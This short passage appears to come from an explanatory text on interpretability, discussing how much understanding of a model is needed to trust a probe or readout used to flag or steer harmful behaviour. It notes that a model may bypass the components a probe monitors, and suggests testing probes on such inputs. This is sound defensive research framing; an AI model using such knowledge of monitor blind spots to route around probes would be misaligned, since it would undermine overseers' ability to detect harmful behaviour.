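How much understanding is necessary depends on the claim. A readout that is accurate on new examples and has few side effects is enough to flag or steer behaviour on inputs like those in the test set. A researcher who claims that a model has no other route to a harmful behaviour would need a nearly complete account of the model, and none exists for a large model. Even partial knowledge of a mechanism can improve a readout. If a researcher knows which heads write the signal that a probe reads and which later components use it, they can look for inputs on which the model bypasses those heads and test the probe there first.
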